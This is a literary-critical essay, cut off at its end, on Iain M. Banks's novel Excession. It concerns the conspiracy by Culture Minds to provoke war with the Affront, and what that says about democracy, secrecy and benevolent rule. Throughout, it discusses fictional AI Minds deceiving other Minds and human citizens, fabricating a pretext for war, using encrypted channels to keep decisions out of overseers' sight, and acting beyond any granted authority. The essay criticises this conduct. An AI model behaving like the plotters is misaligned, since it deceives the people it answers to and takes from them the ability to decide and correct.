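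The Excession's view isn't necessarily fair just because it is an outsider, and it had just released a wave of energy that could have destroyed a ship with people on board. Its report is about whether these civilisations are ready for what lies beyond their universe, and does not settle whether the plotters were right about the Affront or who governs the Culture.

### What became of the plotters?

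The Attitude Adjuster is the only plotter whose end is clear. As for the rest, TV Tropes says the conspiracy of Minds is "apparently punished", but not by whom or how. TV Tropes and Kara.Reviews both discuss the plot and its aftermath, but neither mentions a trial, a ballot, a public inquiry, or any human who had a say in the outcome. Other Minds probably dealt with the plotters among themselves, as they had dealt with everything else in the crisis.

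Kara.Reviews finds it remarkable that the book gives few hints of lasting consequences, even though Culture warships had fired on one another in what was technically a civil war. The reviewer thinks a human empire would have torn itself apart after something similar, and credits the Culture's survival to the way Minds work. Minds may well be better than humans at getting over a quarrel, but it is also easier for them because they don't have to explain it to thirty trillion people.

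In his essay, Banks had given errant machines a choice between agreed redesign, a smaller role and exile, but the Attitude Adjuster never got that choice. The Killing Time did redesign the Attitude Adjuster in a sense, by changing what it thought of itself, but without its cooperation and only so that it would die. The other plotters may have received something closer to the essay's remedies. "Apparently punished" could mean that Minds took away the Not Invented Here's job or asked a guilty ship to leave.

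The essay's remedies may not suit the plotters. Banks meant them for AIs with personality problems, whereas the plotters seem to have been respected Minds who had thought hard about the Affront and reached a moral conclusion. Redesigning them would have meant treating that conclusion as a design fault. Some honest Minds probably sympathized with it a good deal.

Exile would also have been an odd punishment in a society where Minds leave whenever they like. At the end of the novel the Sleeper Service, which had hidden a war fleet from its fellow citizens for decades, sets off with Dajeil on board for a satellite galaxy it chose itself.

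## What did humans know, and what could they have decided?

Dajeil Gelian chooses to leave with the Sleeper Service, but she has no say in the public events that lead up to its departure. Three other humans come close to the crisis: her former lover, Byr Genar-Hofoen; Ulver Seich, a young agent Special Circumstances has just recruited; and Gestra Ishmethit, the caretaker at Pittance. None of them learns about the war plot in time to do anything about it.

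### The diplomat

Genar-Hofoen was better placed than most people to notice that something was wrong. As a Culture diplomat, he had spent two years among the Affront and found them better company than his own people. If citizens had debated whether to fight the Affront, they would have wanted to hear from him, even if they had discounted some of what he said, but Special Circumstances gave him a different job.

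According to the publisher's blurb on Goodreads, Genar-Hofoen was to "steal the soul of a long-dead starship captain". The soul was her recorded personality, stored aboard the Sleeper Service, and her ship had come across something like the Excession about two and a half thousand years earlier. Kirkus Reviews says only that Special Circumstances sent him to investigate the object. But the Interesting Times Gang needed him on the Sleeper Service for another reason, which he did not know. The ship would not go to the Excession without him, and it wanted him there to make peace with Dajeil.

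The blurb says that Special Circumstances ordered Genar-Hofoen to go, which is probably too strong. Special Circumstances rewarded him by turning him into an Affronter, as he wished, and it would not have needed to reward him if he had no choice. He could have refused, but he had to decide without knowing the most important facts.

If he had refused the job, the Sleeper Service might have stayed away with its fleet, the largest force in the story, and the stolen warships would then have reached the Excession without meeting it. This gave him influence over the war, but he could not use it deliberately because he did not know what his answer would affect.

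### The passenger

Dajeil and Genar-Hofoen had once loved each other so much that, through a series of sex changes, each became pregnant by the other. Genar-Hofoen was unfaithful. Dajeil attacked him and killed the child he was carrying, then suspended her own pregnancy and withdrew to the Sleeper Service for forty years. The ship had allowed the affair to develop and, as Fetlińska describes it, deeply regretted how it had ended.

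Dajeil was awake and living in a tower by an artificial sea aboard the ship, though Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks – Human, Posthuman and Beyond Human*, places her among the ship's sleepers. The ship talked to her through an avatar, a human-shaped body it controlled. When it had got Genar-Hofoen on board, she told the avatar that she had thought about it and did not want to see him. "But I brought him all this way!" it cried, and hugged its knees. The ship could outrun anything the Culture sent after it, yet it did not force her to meet him. She did later talk to him, and she decided to have the baby and stay.

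Dajeil could decide what happened to her own body and whom she saw, but she had much less say over where her home was going. The Sleeper Service decided whether to take her into a battle. In SciFi Mind's account, the avatar tells her that the ship is about to undertake a mission that will change her circumstances. This gave her some warning, but the ship was not asking for her permission. According to TV Tropes, she was the only human awake on board, and she had presumably lived beside the secret war fleet without knowing about it. She was still there when the Excession sent its wave of destructive energy towards the ship.

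### The recruit and the caretaker

Seich is new to secret work. TV Tropes notes that Banks introduces her as an academic prodigy and then gives her little chance to show it. She travels with Churt Lyne, a drone that has been a friend of her family for a thousand years, and her main effect on events is to sidetrack Genar-Hofoen. Someone could use an agent like her to keep him off the Sleeper Service, or only to find out why the ship asked for him. A recruit would find it hard to tell which purpose she was serving, because she depended on the Minds and drones that briefed her.

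The secrecy was probably part of the job's attraction. Seich calls the service's most secret code "the Unbreakable, Inviolable, Holy of Holies Special Circumstances M32". Being allowed to use it would have made her feel like an insider, though the code's security did not guarantee that what she was told was true. She could have turned the job down and stayed at home, but then she would have known even less.

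This position is common among the service's human agents. Lawyers, Guns & Money, an American politics blog, describes Zakalwe in *Use of Weapons* as going from one civilisation to another without ever seeing the big picture and hoping that it all serves some greater good. Zakalwe is at least a hardened mercenary who knows that his employers use him.

Gestra Ishmethit had no mission to refuse. He was painfully shy, which is rare in the Culture, and he lived alone at a store of dormant warships in interstellar space because the solitude suited him. Nobody told him that the Affronters were coming or that a Culture ship was helping them, and he died when the Affronters captured the store.

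The plotters may not have wanted him dead, but they can hardly have expected him to be safe when they helped armed members of a species that enjoys hurting others break into the place where he lived alone. By living there he had perhaps accepted a slight risk of an enemy attack, but he had no reason to expect that his own side would let the enemy in. TV Tropes lists him among the characters who seem likely to be important at first and then barely figure in the plot, which may be a weakness in the storytelling, though it fairly reflects how little he counted in the plan.

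### Over their heads

The critic David Pattie, whom Fetlińska quotes, wrote in 2013 that the humans in *Excession* are secondary to a main plot that the Minds play out "over their heads". Fetlińska agrees, and describes the biological population as "blissfully ignorant" of the significant issues the machines deal with.

Pattie is right about the war plot. No human helps plan it, or helps uncover it in a way that changes the result. But "subsidiary" understates the importance of the love affair a little, since the Sleeper Service makes a meeting between two humans its condition for helping in the emergency. The two humans affect the war without having a say in it, because a powerful Mind cares about them.

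In the earlier novel *Consider Phlebas*, set during the Idiran War, a few humans with exceptional powers of reasoning, known as Referers, take part in high-level decisions. In *Excession*, the members of the Interesting Times Gang are all Minds, and they meet in secret, so a human would have had to discover the meetings before trying to influence them.

### How Special Circumstances kept secrets

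The Culture's language, Marain, has versions with different levels of encryption. All citizens can communicate in the basic version, M1. Contact typically uses M8 to M16, and Special Circumstances keeps M32 for its most secret messages. Most Minds, like any human without access to M32, could not follow the messages other Minds were exchanging about the Excession.

The service used the same secrecy to hold back news of the object. One ship Mind complains of its "don't-talk-about-this-or-we'll-pull-your-plugs-out-baby paranoia". The service had a case for keeping quiet, because other civilisations might have raced to claim the Excession, as the Affront eventually did. But secrecy also let the Minds choose who would deal with the object, send ships towards it and make bargains such as the one over Genar-Hofoen. Citizens who heard later would have been commenting on arrangements already under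 way.

Secrecy also made it harder to ask questions. The Culture has enormous public databases, and a Mind can search them almost instantly, but a search may reveal what the searcher is interested in. In a passage that Fetlińska quotes, Banks writes that anyone who needed to keep an inquiry secret had to use "the slow way, the messy way, the physical way", which meant that someone had to go and look. Even a Mind could therefore lose much of its advantage when it had to hide what it was doing from other Minds.

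Ordinary people had no comparable way to check. Most of them carry a neural lace that connects them to information databases, and one character who has his removed for a month-long festival finds that he no longer knows exactly what time it is or where he is in the habitat. Leach describes another link, a pen-shaped terminal that can call for help if its owner falls off a cliff but also lets the machines track people. An Orbital's residents get much of their news through its Hub, which Banks describes as their library and general information point. If the Hub believed that the Affront had attacked without provocation, it would have passed on the plotters' story in good faith.

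### The Minds that did not know

Most Minds were in the same position as that Hub. Neither the honest members of the Interesting Times Gang nor the Minds of the stolen warships knew who had arranged the theft, and some of those Minds died without finding out. The Mind at Pittance, whose whole job was to protect the warships, failed to do so.

Drones are machines, but they could no more follow a conversation among Minds than Genar-Hofoen could. The Affronters who robbed Pittance knew that a Culture warship had helped them, though they misunderstood why. Almost no one in the Culture knew about the ship's help at the time, and it would have alarmed every honest Mind.

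The plotters kept the secret within a small group and deceived everyone else, Minds and humans alike. Still, the deceived Minds could respond in ways that humans could not. The Shoot Them Later had a place in the Gang, and the Killing Time could chase a fleet. All the known plotters were Minds, and so were the citizens who did most to stop them. A human who had guessed the truth would have needed a friendly Mind to do much about it.

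### The war the Culture voted on

Before the Idiran War, by contrast, the Culture held a vote, and the losing minority left as the Peace faction. Banks writes that many in the faction refused to rejoin after the war unless the majority renounced the future use of force, which it evidently would not do. The majority had accepted a lasting split to keep war as an option, so citizens might have voted for a war against the Affront too.

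The Affront's cruelty was no secret, so the plotters could have argued openly for attacking them and asked the Culture's humans to vote on it. They might have lost, and even if they had won, the debate would have warned the Affront and made the Culture look like the aggressor. They could hardly have held a public vote on tricking the Affront into striking first, because the vote would have exposed the trick.

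The comparison is limited because the Idirans' conquests gave people an obvious question to vote on, while with the Affront there was no such question until the plotters created one. But this makes the secrecy more serious, because the plotters chose when the Culture would face the question of war and what it would believe when it did.

### What would a ballot have decided?

Several characters in the series wonder whether the Culture's democracy is partly a sham, and whether the Minds steer their own citizens much as Contact steers other societies. The war plot shows one way this could happen. Under Banks's rules, citizens control policy by voting, but someone must first propose a ballot, and nobody proposes a ballot on a choice they do not know exists. The plotters hid their decision to provoke the Affront, so citizens still had the right to vote but no control over that decision.

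A vote after the theft might have been worse than no vote. Suppose the Affront had kept the fleet and the Culture had held a vote across its ships and habitats, as it did over war with the Idirans. Voters would have weighed war against the danger of letting a cruel enemy keep hundreds of stolen warships. They would not have known that some of their own Minds had arranged the theft, or that they could deal with those Minds first. A fairly counted majority for war would have given the plotters what they wanted and made it look like the people's decision.

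If the plan was older than the Excession, there was plenty of time to ask humans whether the Culture should fight the Affront. One excuse for leaving them out is that they are too slow to supervise a battle that lasts microseconds, but Minds could have directed the fighting after humans had voted on whether to go to war.

The argument is weaker as an account of the Culture in general. It shows that a few Minds could keep one very important decision from the voters, but not that Minds usually do this or that they choose what ordinary habitats vote on. The plotters also hid the facts from other Minds, so a Mind's vote was no better informed than a human's unless that Mind had found them out for itself.

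Banks shows readers the Minds' secret messages, so they can easily miss how little the Culture's citizens knew. A Strange Horizons review of *Matter*, a later Culture novel, criticizes the book for tending to put the reader "back at the chateau with the generals", where doctoring the evidence seems sensible because the masses cannot handle the truth. The remark is sarcastic, but it describes *Excession* well. The Minds did not consult the Culture's thirty trillion people, though a reader who follows the debates for four hundred pages may feel consulted.

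### Secret wars in elected states

A defender of the Culture can reply that voters in elected states do not control covert action either. In 1956 the British and French governments secretly agreed with Israel that it would attack Egypt, giving them an excuse to intervene and try to retake the Suez Canal. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, denied in Parliament that he had known about the attack in advance. British voters had no more chance to approve this plan than the Culture's citizens had to approve the war plot, yet few people conclude that Britain was not a democracy.

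This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks one secret war proves that a society's votes are meaningless. It also explains why Special Circumstances might keep some secrets without being a tyranny, since no government publishes the names of its spies. But it shows only that elected states have the same problem, and the people those states deceive are entitled to complain too.

It also leaves out what happens when the secret emerges. Members of Parliament could question Eden about what he had done in office. He resigned in January 1957, officially because of ill health. Voters could have thrown out his party at the next election, though they kept it in power. The plotters in Excession had no constituents or terms of office, so no one could vote them out.

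Unlike British voters, the Culture's citizens can take their habitat out of the Culture if they dislike a war, as the Peace faction did. But the Peace faction left before the fighting started, when everyone knew a war was coming. The Affront war ended so quickly that people who objected to it, if they ever learned how it had begun, could leave only after it was over.

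## Was the plot benevolent?

The plotters' secrecy does not by itself show that they meant harm, since a benevolent dictator also acts without asking permission. They seem to have wanted to end a great deal of suffering. But for the plot to be benevolent, they also needed good reason to think that their war would help the people it was for, without demanding more sacrifice than those people and everyone else could reasonably be expected to accept.

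### The case for the war

The case for the war starts with the Affront's victims, who suffered every day. The Culture was strong enough to stop their suffering but relied on containment instead. Minds live for thousands of years and can wait, but many of the victims would die before containment worked, if it ever did.

Most people think that someone who could easily stop a killing but does nothing is partly to blame. In *Why the Culture Wins*, an essay on the series, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) recalls the puzzle of whether a time traveller should strangle the infant Hitler. He writes that the Culture really faces such choices, and he finds sitting back and doing nothing "morally counterintuitive to say the least". Banks had some sympathy with this view. Speaking to Roberts about human violence, he said that societies need to understand people who choose to hurt others because societies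 ultimately have to "alter or preempt" what those people do.

The plotters also had a reason to prefer war to more talking. If the Attitude Adjuster was right that the Affront valued cruelty for its own sake, persuasion would keep failing. A war might be short, because the Culture was so much stronger. The war against the Idirans, who had been close to the Culture's equals, caused 851.4 billion casualties and destroyed over 91 million ships, by the figures Heath cites. The Affront were still expanding, so fighting them while they were weak might have prevented a worse war later.

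John Stuart Mill, a traditional defender of non-intervention, might have accepted part of this case. In an 1859 essay, he argued that foreigners should generally not overthrow a people's own rulers for them, because people rarely keep a freedom they have not won themselves. But he made an exception for people under foreign rule, who may be unable to defeat their rulers alone. That exception covers the Affront's subject species but not the Affront's own females and junior males. Still, it seems harsh to tell the females to win their own freedom when the Affront had redesigned their bodies to make them suffer.

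Banks makes it easy to side with the plotters. The Red Train Blog, a personal blog, describes the Affront as so violent towards every other creature that readers sympathise with the Culture. But disgust at the Affront shows only that something should have been done about them, not that this plan was a good one.

### Brown's liberal utopia

Chris Brown, an international relations scholar, treated the Culture's interventions as a serious political question in "'Special Circumstances': Intervention by a Liberal Utopia", published in the journal *Millennium* in 2001. The LSE, where he was a professor, lists it among several pieces he wrote around then on ethics and foreign policy. Another was "A qualified defence of the use of force for 'humanitarian' reasons" (2001), for a special journal issue on Kosovo, where NATO had gone to war in 1999 without UN Security Council approval.

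Brown thinks that the missions of Special Circumstances resemble Western military interventions to some degree, but he insists that the Culture is not simply the West in disguise. For Banks, he writes, it represents "the best of what, in the absence of scarcity, the West could become". Scarcity greatly affects how far anyone should trust an intervention. People suspect a state that invades its neighbour of wanting oil, land or markets. The Culture needs none of these, so it could claim more convincingly than any real government to be acting for the victims' sake.

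This helps the plotters only on the question of motive, since people with nothing to gain can still do the wrong thing. Brown is a little more wary in a later review, *Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). He compares the Culture's interventions to the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states may have to act when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and adds that the Culture "is pretty sure it knows best". UN member states endorsed the principle in 2005 on the understanding that any use of force would go through the Security Council. The Council is a deeply imperfect judge, but it is separate from the state proposing to intervene, and the plotters had no separate judge.

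Brown calls the Minds essentially benign, with "a degree of darkness" in those that "brood too long on human folly". This fits the Attitude Adjuster well, except that it had been brooding on the Affront rather than human folly. He also credits the Minds with "a decidedly un-human commitment to honesty", but this fits *Excession* poorly because several Minds spend most of the book lying to the others.

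Deception was not new to the Culture. *A Political History of the Future* (2018), a critic's look back at the series, notes that Special Circumstances sometimes stages coups and civil wars in the hope of better results later, and finds it hard to tell whether Banks wants readers to approve or be horrified. The plotters could cite centuries of precedent for what they did to the Affront, but not for what they did to their own side.

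### Deaths that nobody agreed to

Every war kills people who never agreed to it. Defenders of humanitarian war usually answer that an intervener may cause some innocent deaths if it does not intend them and the good it does is great enough. This defense might excuse the death of Gestra Ishmethit, the caretaker at Pittance, because the plotters' plan would have worked just as well if he had been away.

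The conspirators' treatment of the stolen warships' Minds is harder to excuse. The plan needed these ships to fight for the Affront and lose, so it depended on putting them in danger. The Attitude Adjuster used these fellow citizens as tools and lied to keep them obedient. Some might have volunteered if they had known the truth, since as warships they might have hated the Affront as much as it did. But any ship that refused could have exposed the plot, so the Attitude Adjuster asked none of them.

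The plotters do not seem to have asked the Affront's victims either. Their case rests heavily on the victims' interests, but they decided for themselves what those interests were. People in constant pain would presumably want someone to stop it, but they might not all want a war fought across their worlds by a power that had not said what it would do afterwards. Special Circumstances routinely places agents in other societies, so the plotters could probably have found out.

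### What did the pretext justify?

The plotters wanted war because of the Affront's cruelty, and they arranged the theft at Pittance to give the Culture a pretext. The pretext made the war easier to win support for, but no more just. If the cruelty was bad enough to justify a war, the Culture did not need the theft, and if it wasn't, a theft that Culture Minds had set up could hardly make the difference.

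A supporter of the plot could accept this and say that the plot was meant to win support for the war. The plotters believed that they were right, that other Minds and citizens were too cautious, and that lying was the quickest way to overcome their resistance. Most people would lie to save a life, but usually to the attacker. The plotters also lied to the people whose job was to judge whether they were right. Some of those people had good reasons for caution that the plotters may not have thought of.

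NATO's war over Kosovo is a useful comparison. An independent commission later called it illegal but legitimate, roughly the verdict the plotters might have hoped for. But NATO governments announced the war and gave humanitarian reasons for it, so critics could dispute those reasons while it was going on. The plotters hid their reasons, so critics of a war against the Affront would have argued about the theft that served as its pretext.

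The lie would also have done harm after the war. Other civilisations that learned of it would have had reason to doubt the Culture the next time it said that someone had attacked it, or offered friendship to a society it disapproved of. The Affront had been asking for good relations when the plotters set the trap. Peaceful persuasion depends on trust, so a successful plot could have made it harder to help the victims of another society like the Affront without a war.

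### Gold in the hills

The plotters may also have had a less noble motive. According to a widely read online summary of the novel, which cites Brown's 2001 article, Banks described some of the Minds as behaving like "barbarian kings presented with the promise of gold in the hills". If Banks did say this, he came close to confirming that greed for the Excession had corrupted them.

The line is more likely to come from the novel than from a comment Banks made about it. Brown's article is an essay about the fiction, not an interview, and the wording is very close to a complaint by the ship Anticipation of a New Lover's Arrival that the Minds had become like "kings of old" fighting over treasure. Brown probably quoted or paraphrased the ship, and later readers took its opinion for the author's. If so, the line is the judgment of one Mind in the middle of a crisis, which deserves attention but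 could be wrong.

The gold in the comparison stands for the Excession, and the comparison leaves out the Affront's victims. It is therefore a better criticism of the Minds who hurried to control the object than of those who wanted the war. But a plotter could have wanted both the object and the war. The Excession offered knowledge that even the Culture lacked, and a Mind that hoped to gain from the crisis would have found it convenient to believe that the crisis was also good for the Affront's slaves and females. Brown's point about scarcity is also weaker here, because the Excession was one of the few things in the galaxy that the Culture could not make.

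### What were the odds?

The plotters' argument depended heavily on their forecasts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a war would do as much harm as ten years of Affront cruelty, and that without a war the cruelty would last another fifty years. The war would then be worth fighting if it had better than a one-in-five chance of ending the cruelty. But if patient diplomacy would have ended the cruelty in fifteen years, the war would need better than a two-in-three chance. The argument therefore relied heavily on the plotters' belief that persuasion had failed, which came partly from a warship that had already lost patience.

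The Excession makes the war's expected outcome much worse. Suppose there was a one per cent chance that a battle beside it would do as much harm as ten thousand years of Affront cruelty. The expected harm from that risk alone would equal a hundred years of cruelty, twice what a completely successful war could prevent. One per cent is a guess, but the plotters could not have made a better estimate, because there was almost no record from which to predict what the Excession would do when a war fleet arrived.

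Banks doubts that Minds can predict well enough to take such decisions, even though they think far faster than humans and know far more. In *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), he explains that a simulation detailed enough to predict how a society will behave may contain simulated people who can really suffer, and that switching it off would kill them. Minds are therefore reluctant to run such simulations and often have to rely on cruder methods and guesswork. A scrupulous Mind could not have simulated the Affront war a million times in private and picked the best version.

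The war reformed nobody. The plan went wrong because the plotters overlooked the Sleeper Service's hidden fleet of 80,000 warships, which was on their own side. This suggests that they were much too sure of themselves, though they could call it bad luck, since they could not have known about the fleet.

### Proof, rather than assertion

Fourteen years after *Excession*, Banks told Roberts that he had always expected the Culture to prove, "rather than simply assert", that its conduct was generally right, including its uninvited interference in other societies. The justification always had "something to do with statistics". This standard was hardly hostile to the Culture, since Banks admitted that his books probably endorsed its point of view too much.

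The word "generally" matters because statistics cannot prove that a particular intervention will work. They can show that interventions of a certain kind have left societies better off than they would otherwise have been. This requires a comparison, and the Culture sometimes leaves a society alone to provide one. In Banks's novella *The State of the Art*, a Contact ship visits Earth in 1977. *Iain Banks & The Culture* (Arnott, 2011) quotes a passage in which the narrator, a Contact agent called Diziet Sma, says she wanted "maximum interference" and a programme that Trotsky would have been proud of. The Culture instead leaves Earth as a control, to see how such a planet develops without help.

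This decision is rather chilling for people on Earth, and Sma's anger at it is much like the plotters' anger over the Affront. But she argued her case and lost, and the Culture kept its evidence, whereas the plotters did not let anyone overrule them.

Banks also wrote about an intervention that failed badly. In *Look to Windward*, the Culture secretly interferes in the politics of the Chelgrians, a species with an oppressive caste system, to make them more equal, and causes a civil war between the castes that kills billions. Roberts asked Banks whether this showed that the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks thought it proved only that nobody gets it right every time, even with good statistics and the best of intentions. He said the Culture had got it wrong, "but at least they admit it", and that the lesson would change the statistics and make later interventions "less risk-keen".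 He wanted readers to see how guilty the Culture felt and that the disaster was almost unique.

The Chelgrian war shows what the plotters were risking, although they could not have learned from it because it takes place about three centuries after the events of *Excession*. The Chelgrian caste system was as real an injustice as the Affront's cruelty, and billions of people died even though the Culture had far more practice at intervening by then.

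Banks's defence also depends on the Culture admitting the mistake. The war plot was meant to prevent this, and it would have corrupted the evidence that was supposed to justify what the Culture does. If the plot had worked as planned, the Culture would have recorded an unprovoked attack by the Affront, followed by a defensive war. If that war had gone as badly as the Chelgrian one, nobody would have counted it as a failed intervention, because nobody would have known it was an intervention. Worse, the Culture might have concluded that containing a cruel neighbour leads to a surprise attack, and gone to war sooner the next time.

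The plotters could have kept an honest record and published it after the war, as some governments open their secret files after a few decades. This would have let others learn from the plot, and it is the best way to reconcile secrecy with Banks's standard. But the proof would have come too late for anyone who died, and there is no sign that the plotters planned to admit what they had done. Their calculations may well have been excellent, but as long as only they could check them, the rest of the Culture would have had to take their word for it.

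In the interview, Banks said that at its worst the Culture is like the lady of the manor taking baskets of food to the village poor, which is "still better than nothing". He thought the comparison unfair in one way, because the lady may share the blame for the villagers' poverty, while the Culture helps "in situations it did nothing to bring into being". That defence applies to the Affront's cruelty but not to the war, which the plotters brought about.

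### Why does the Culture interfere at all?

Heath's explanation of the Culture's interventions makes them look less purely benevolent. He quotes *Consider Phlebas*, in which Banks writes that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless", which its humans and machines share. Contact's "secular evangelism" meets that need. Heath says that people inside the Culture see Contact as making sure the good side wins, while an outsider would see the Culture turning every society it meets into a copy of itself. He argues that the Culture has no other purpose.

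In *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth*, Werner Binder (2020) sees something similar in liberal societies generally, whose ideals can inspire "an almost religious devotion". Heath also cites a character in *Use of Weapons* who doubts that the Culture is as disinterested as it claims, suspects it of believing that "every civilization should be run by its machines", and adds that fewer people want that.

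Help can be valuable even when the helper needs to feel useful. Many doctors enjoy being needed, and their patients still get better. But people with this need have a strong incentive to believe they are doing good, which is a reason to check their results. This is a real concern with the plotters, who were very capable beings with a cruel neighbour and a policy of waiting, and a war would have given them something to do.

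As an account of the whole Culture, though, Heath's theory fits this episode badly. If the Culture existed only to reproduce itself, it would have remade the Affront after beating them, but it left them alone. Before the war, it was so unwilling to attack them that the plotters had to trick it into fighting. The missionary zeal Heath describes seems to have been much stronger in a few Minds than in the Culture as a whole.

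### Benevolent towards whom?

A benevolent dictatorship acts for the good of its own subjects. The plotters wanted to help people outside the Culture, so even a successful war would not have shown that Minds rule the Culture's citizens kindly. A ruler's treatment of foreigners doesn't show how he treats his own people, since a king can give generously to foreign beggars and neglect his subjects.

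The Culture's citizens had little to gain from the war. The only danger they faced from the Affront was the one the plotters created. The plot killed some of them and exposed many more to whatever the Excession might do. Heath describes one way they might have benefited, by feeling that their comfortable society was doing some good in the galaxy. But they could not have taken pride in the rescue, because they would have believed they were defending themselves against an attack.

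The evidence that Minds are good to citizens comes from the long, safe and pleasant lives that most people in the Culture lead, rather than from the plot. Some readers care much more about this than about foreign policy. Gillis, for example, attacks the Culture's secrecy but is largely indifferent to its wars. But the Culture's foreign policy was the only part of it that mattered to the Affront's victims.

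If the plot had succeeded, the distinction would have become harder to draw. The Culture would have had to impose new rules on the Affront, who would have had no say in them and no way to remove the Minds enforcing them. Those Minds would have ruled for the good of the Affront's females, junior males and subject species, against the wishes of nearly everyone who had held power over those groups.

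## Does the plot reveal hidden rulers or a faction that broke the rules?

The plot failed, so no Mind came to govern the Affront. But the attempt may show who has power inside the Culture. The plotters may be its real rulers, who normally don't need to reveal themselves, or they may be a faction that acted in secret because nobody had given it the right to start a war. Both accounts fit most of the events in the novel, so choosing between them depends largely on what counts as ruling.

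### Who can suspend the rules?

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, opened *Political Theology* (1922) with a test for finding a country's real ruler: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception". He used "sovereign" to mean the highest authority in a state, which no one else can overrule. Constitutions usually give this position to a king, a parliament or the people, but Schmitt thought someone else might hold it in practice.

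Schmitt argued that people write laws for normal conditions. A constitution can provide for emergencies, but no one can foresee every emergency or what each will require. In a rebellion or an invasion, someone has to decide whether things are bad enough to set the ordinary rules aside, and then what to do instead. No one can settle either question by consulting the rules, because the dispute is over whether to follow them. If everyone else accepts one person's answer, that person is the sovereign, however little he interferes the rest of the time. Schmitt called a period without the ordinary rules a state of exception.

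Germany soon provided an example. Its 1919 constitution let the president suspend several basic rights when public order was in serious danger. In February 1933, the day after a fire gutted the parliament building, President Hindenburg used this power at the request of Hitler's government to suspend freedom of speech, assembly and the press, which the Nazis never restored.

Schmitt made emergencies sound more lawless than they have to be. The Roman republic appointed dictators to deal with crises, but normally for no more than six months, and many modern constitutions require parliament to approve or renew a state of emergency. A leader who declares an emergency under these limits still has to answer to other people, so it matters who can end the emergency as well as who can declare it.

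By Schmitt's test, the Culture's everyday politics are poor evidence of who is in charge. Norman retells a dispute from *Look to Windward* in which Bregan Latrey wants to build a cable car system across a wilderness on Masaq' Orbital. The Hub Mind refuses to build it but gives him the manufacturing capacity to do it himself. Opponents called the Preservationeers start undoing his work. The residents then hold a long series of votes, including votes on who may vote, and eventually let him finish if he agrees not to do the same elsewhere.

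The Mind treats everyone fairly, but it has little to lose in an argument about cable cars. Schmitt would ask who decides when much more is at stake. In *Excession*, a group of Minds takes charge of an object that might destroy the Culture, and some of them work to start a war, apparently without a vote on either.

### Special Circumstances as the exception

The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan apply Schmitt's idea to Special Circumstances. They begin with a passage from *Consider Phlebas* that describes the service as "the elite of the elite, in a society which abhorred elitism", and as secretive in a society that practically worships openness. The passage adds that Special Circumstances is the part of the Culture that best represents what it stands for, though it is also the least like the Culture's daily life.

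They conclude that Special Circumstances is a moral justification as well as an organisation, "a sovereign decision arising in confrontation with an existential threat". The Culture disapproves of violence and deceit, but its secret service decides when to use them anyway, breaking the Culture's values in order to defend them. In *The Player of Games*, for instance, the Minds manipulate a Culture citizen into entering a tournament that decides who rules the Empire of Azad. The emperor is dead by the end, and the empire is collapsing. Norman notes that Special Circumstances had hidden the empire's existence from most of the Culture's citizens.

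Characters in *Excession* know that the service has this freedom. Genar-Hofoen tells his uncle that its members "tend to play by slightly different rules" from the rest of Contact.

The passage from *Consider Phlebas* is weaker evidence than it looks. As Norman points out, the reader gets it from the perspective of Horza, who hates the Culture. Boucher and McAvan also quote it as calling the service the cutting edge of the Culture's "interfering domestic policy", where Norman quotes "diplomatic". "Diplomatic" is surely right, because the service works on other societies. This matters because a service that could suspend the rules at home would be a good candidate for the Culture's sovereign, whereas most countries have a service that breaks the rules abroad.

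Boucher and McAvan discuss the war plot mainly as another case of the Culture manipulating outsiders. It would have served their argument better as a case of Minds using the methods of Special Circumstances against the Culture itself. These Minds lied to the Culture's warships and its emergency committee, and they intended its citizens to believe the same story.

Even so, the plotters would be odd sovereigns. The Affront were cruel but did not threaten the Culture's survival, so the plotters had to create an emergency. The power to create an emergency is of little use without the authority to act on it afterwards, even though it may look greater than the power Schmitt described. Hindenburg could sign a decree that police across Germany would enforce, whereas the plotters, after the theft at Pittance, had to hope that the rest of the Culture would react as they wanted. If the Not Invented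 Here was one of them, it could use its position as coordinator to recommend war but could not order the Culture to fight.

### Did the plotters want to avoid a fight?

Boucher and McAvan instead write that the Minds "split into two camps", one that wants to approach the Excession's makers with curiosity and openness, and the other that wants to trap and defeat the Affront "without having to actually fight them".

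The idea that the plotters want to avoid a battle is hard to reconcile with their actions. They help the Affront steal hundreds of warships, and their plan to reform the Affront depends on winning a war.

Boucher and McAvan may have been thinking of how Special Circumstances usually works. They say elsewhere that it generally prefers "subtle entrapment and cultural sabotage" to direct violence, which describes the Azad mission well. Or they may have been thinking of the ending, when the Sleeper Service's enormous fleet helps to stop the war before it spreads, though that fleet was not part of the plan.

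The Minds were also split into more than two camps. Some suspected a plot and investigated it, many knew nothing about it, and the Sleeper Service had spent decades on a project of its own.

The mistake about the war affects the argument about who rules. A few agents can carry out a trick like the one in Azad by themselves, but the plotters needed the rest of the Culture to fight. Schmitt's sovereign announces a decision and other people obey, whereas the plotters could not order the Culture to go to war. They had to falsify evidence to create a pretext, so that others would make the decision for them.

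Tricking the Culture into war would have given a few Minds real and alarming power, but it would not have made them its rulers. They would have settled the question of war for everyone, and nobody would have known. Someone who believes in hidden rulers can reply that deception controls people more completely than orders do, because people who are deceived think the choice was theirs and so don't know there is an order to refuse. But the plotters could have kept that control only until someone discovered the lie.

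### Readers who miss the irony

Boucher and McAvan's article is mainly about technology executives who admire Banks. Elon Musk has called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" and named his family office Excession. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his reading club. Boucher and McAvan argue that such readers miss Banks's irony and take the books as permission for superior minds to manipulate everyone else for a good end. In their view, this reading helps the executives justify the disruption that AI may cause before it brings the abundance they expect.

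The ending of *Excession* is central to this argument. The object is at least as far above the Culture as the Culture is above the Affront, so by the plotters' reasoning it could have tried to reform the Culture, but it leaves instead. Boucher and McAvan think that only an ironic reader will notice this contrast, and that a reader who takes the book at face value will find a series of ever more powerful beings, each entitled to manipulate the ones below it.

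This is a good account of the ending, but there is little evidence about what the executives think. A company name and a book recommendation show that someone likes a novel, not that he sides with its conspirators. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has praised the series as the best picture of life after human-level AI, which sounds more like admiration for the Culture's comfortable daily life than for its secret service. Boucher and McAvan also partly blame the novels, which they say "normalise" an order where superintelligent machines govern. If they are right, the executives have not entirely misread Banks. Either way, the executives' opinion of the Minds cannot settle whether the Minds rule the Culture.

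### A faction without authority

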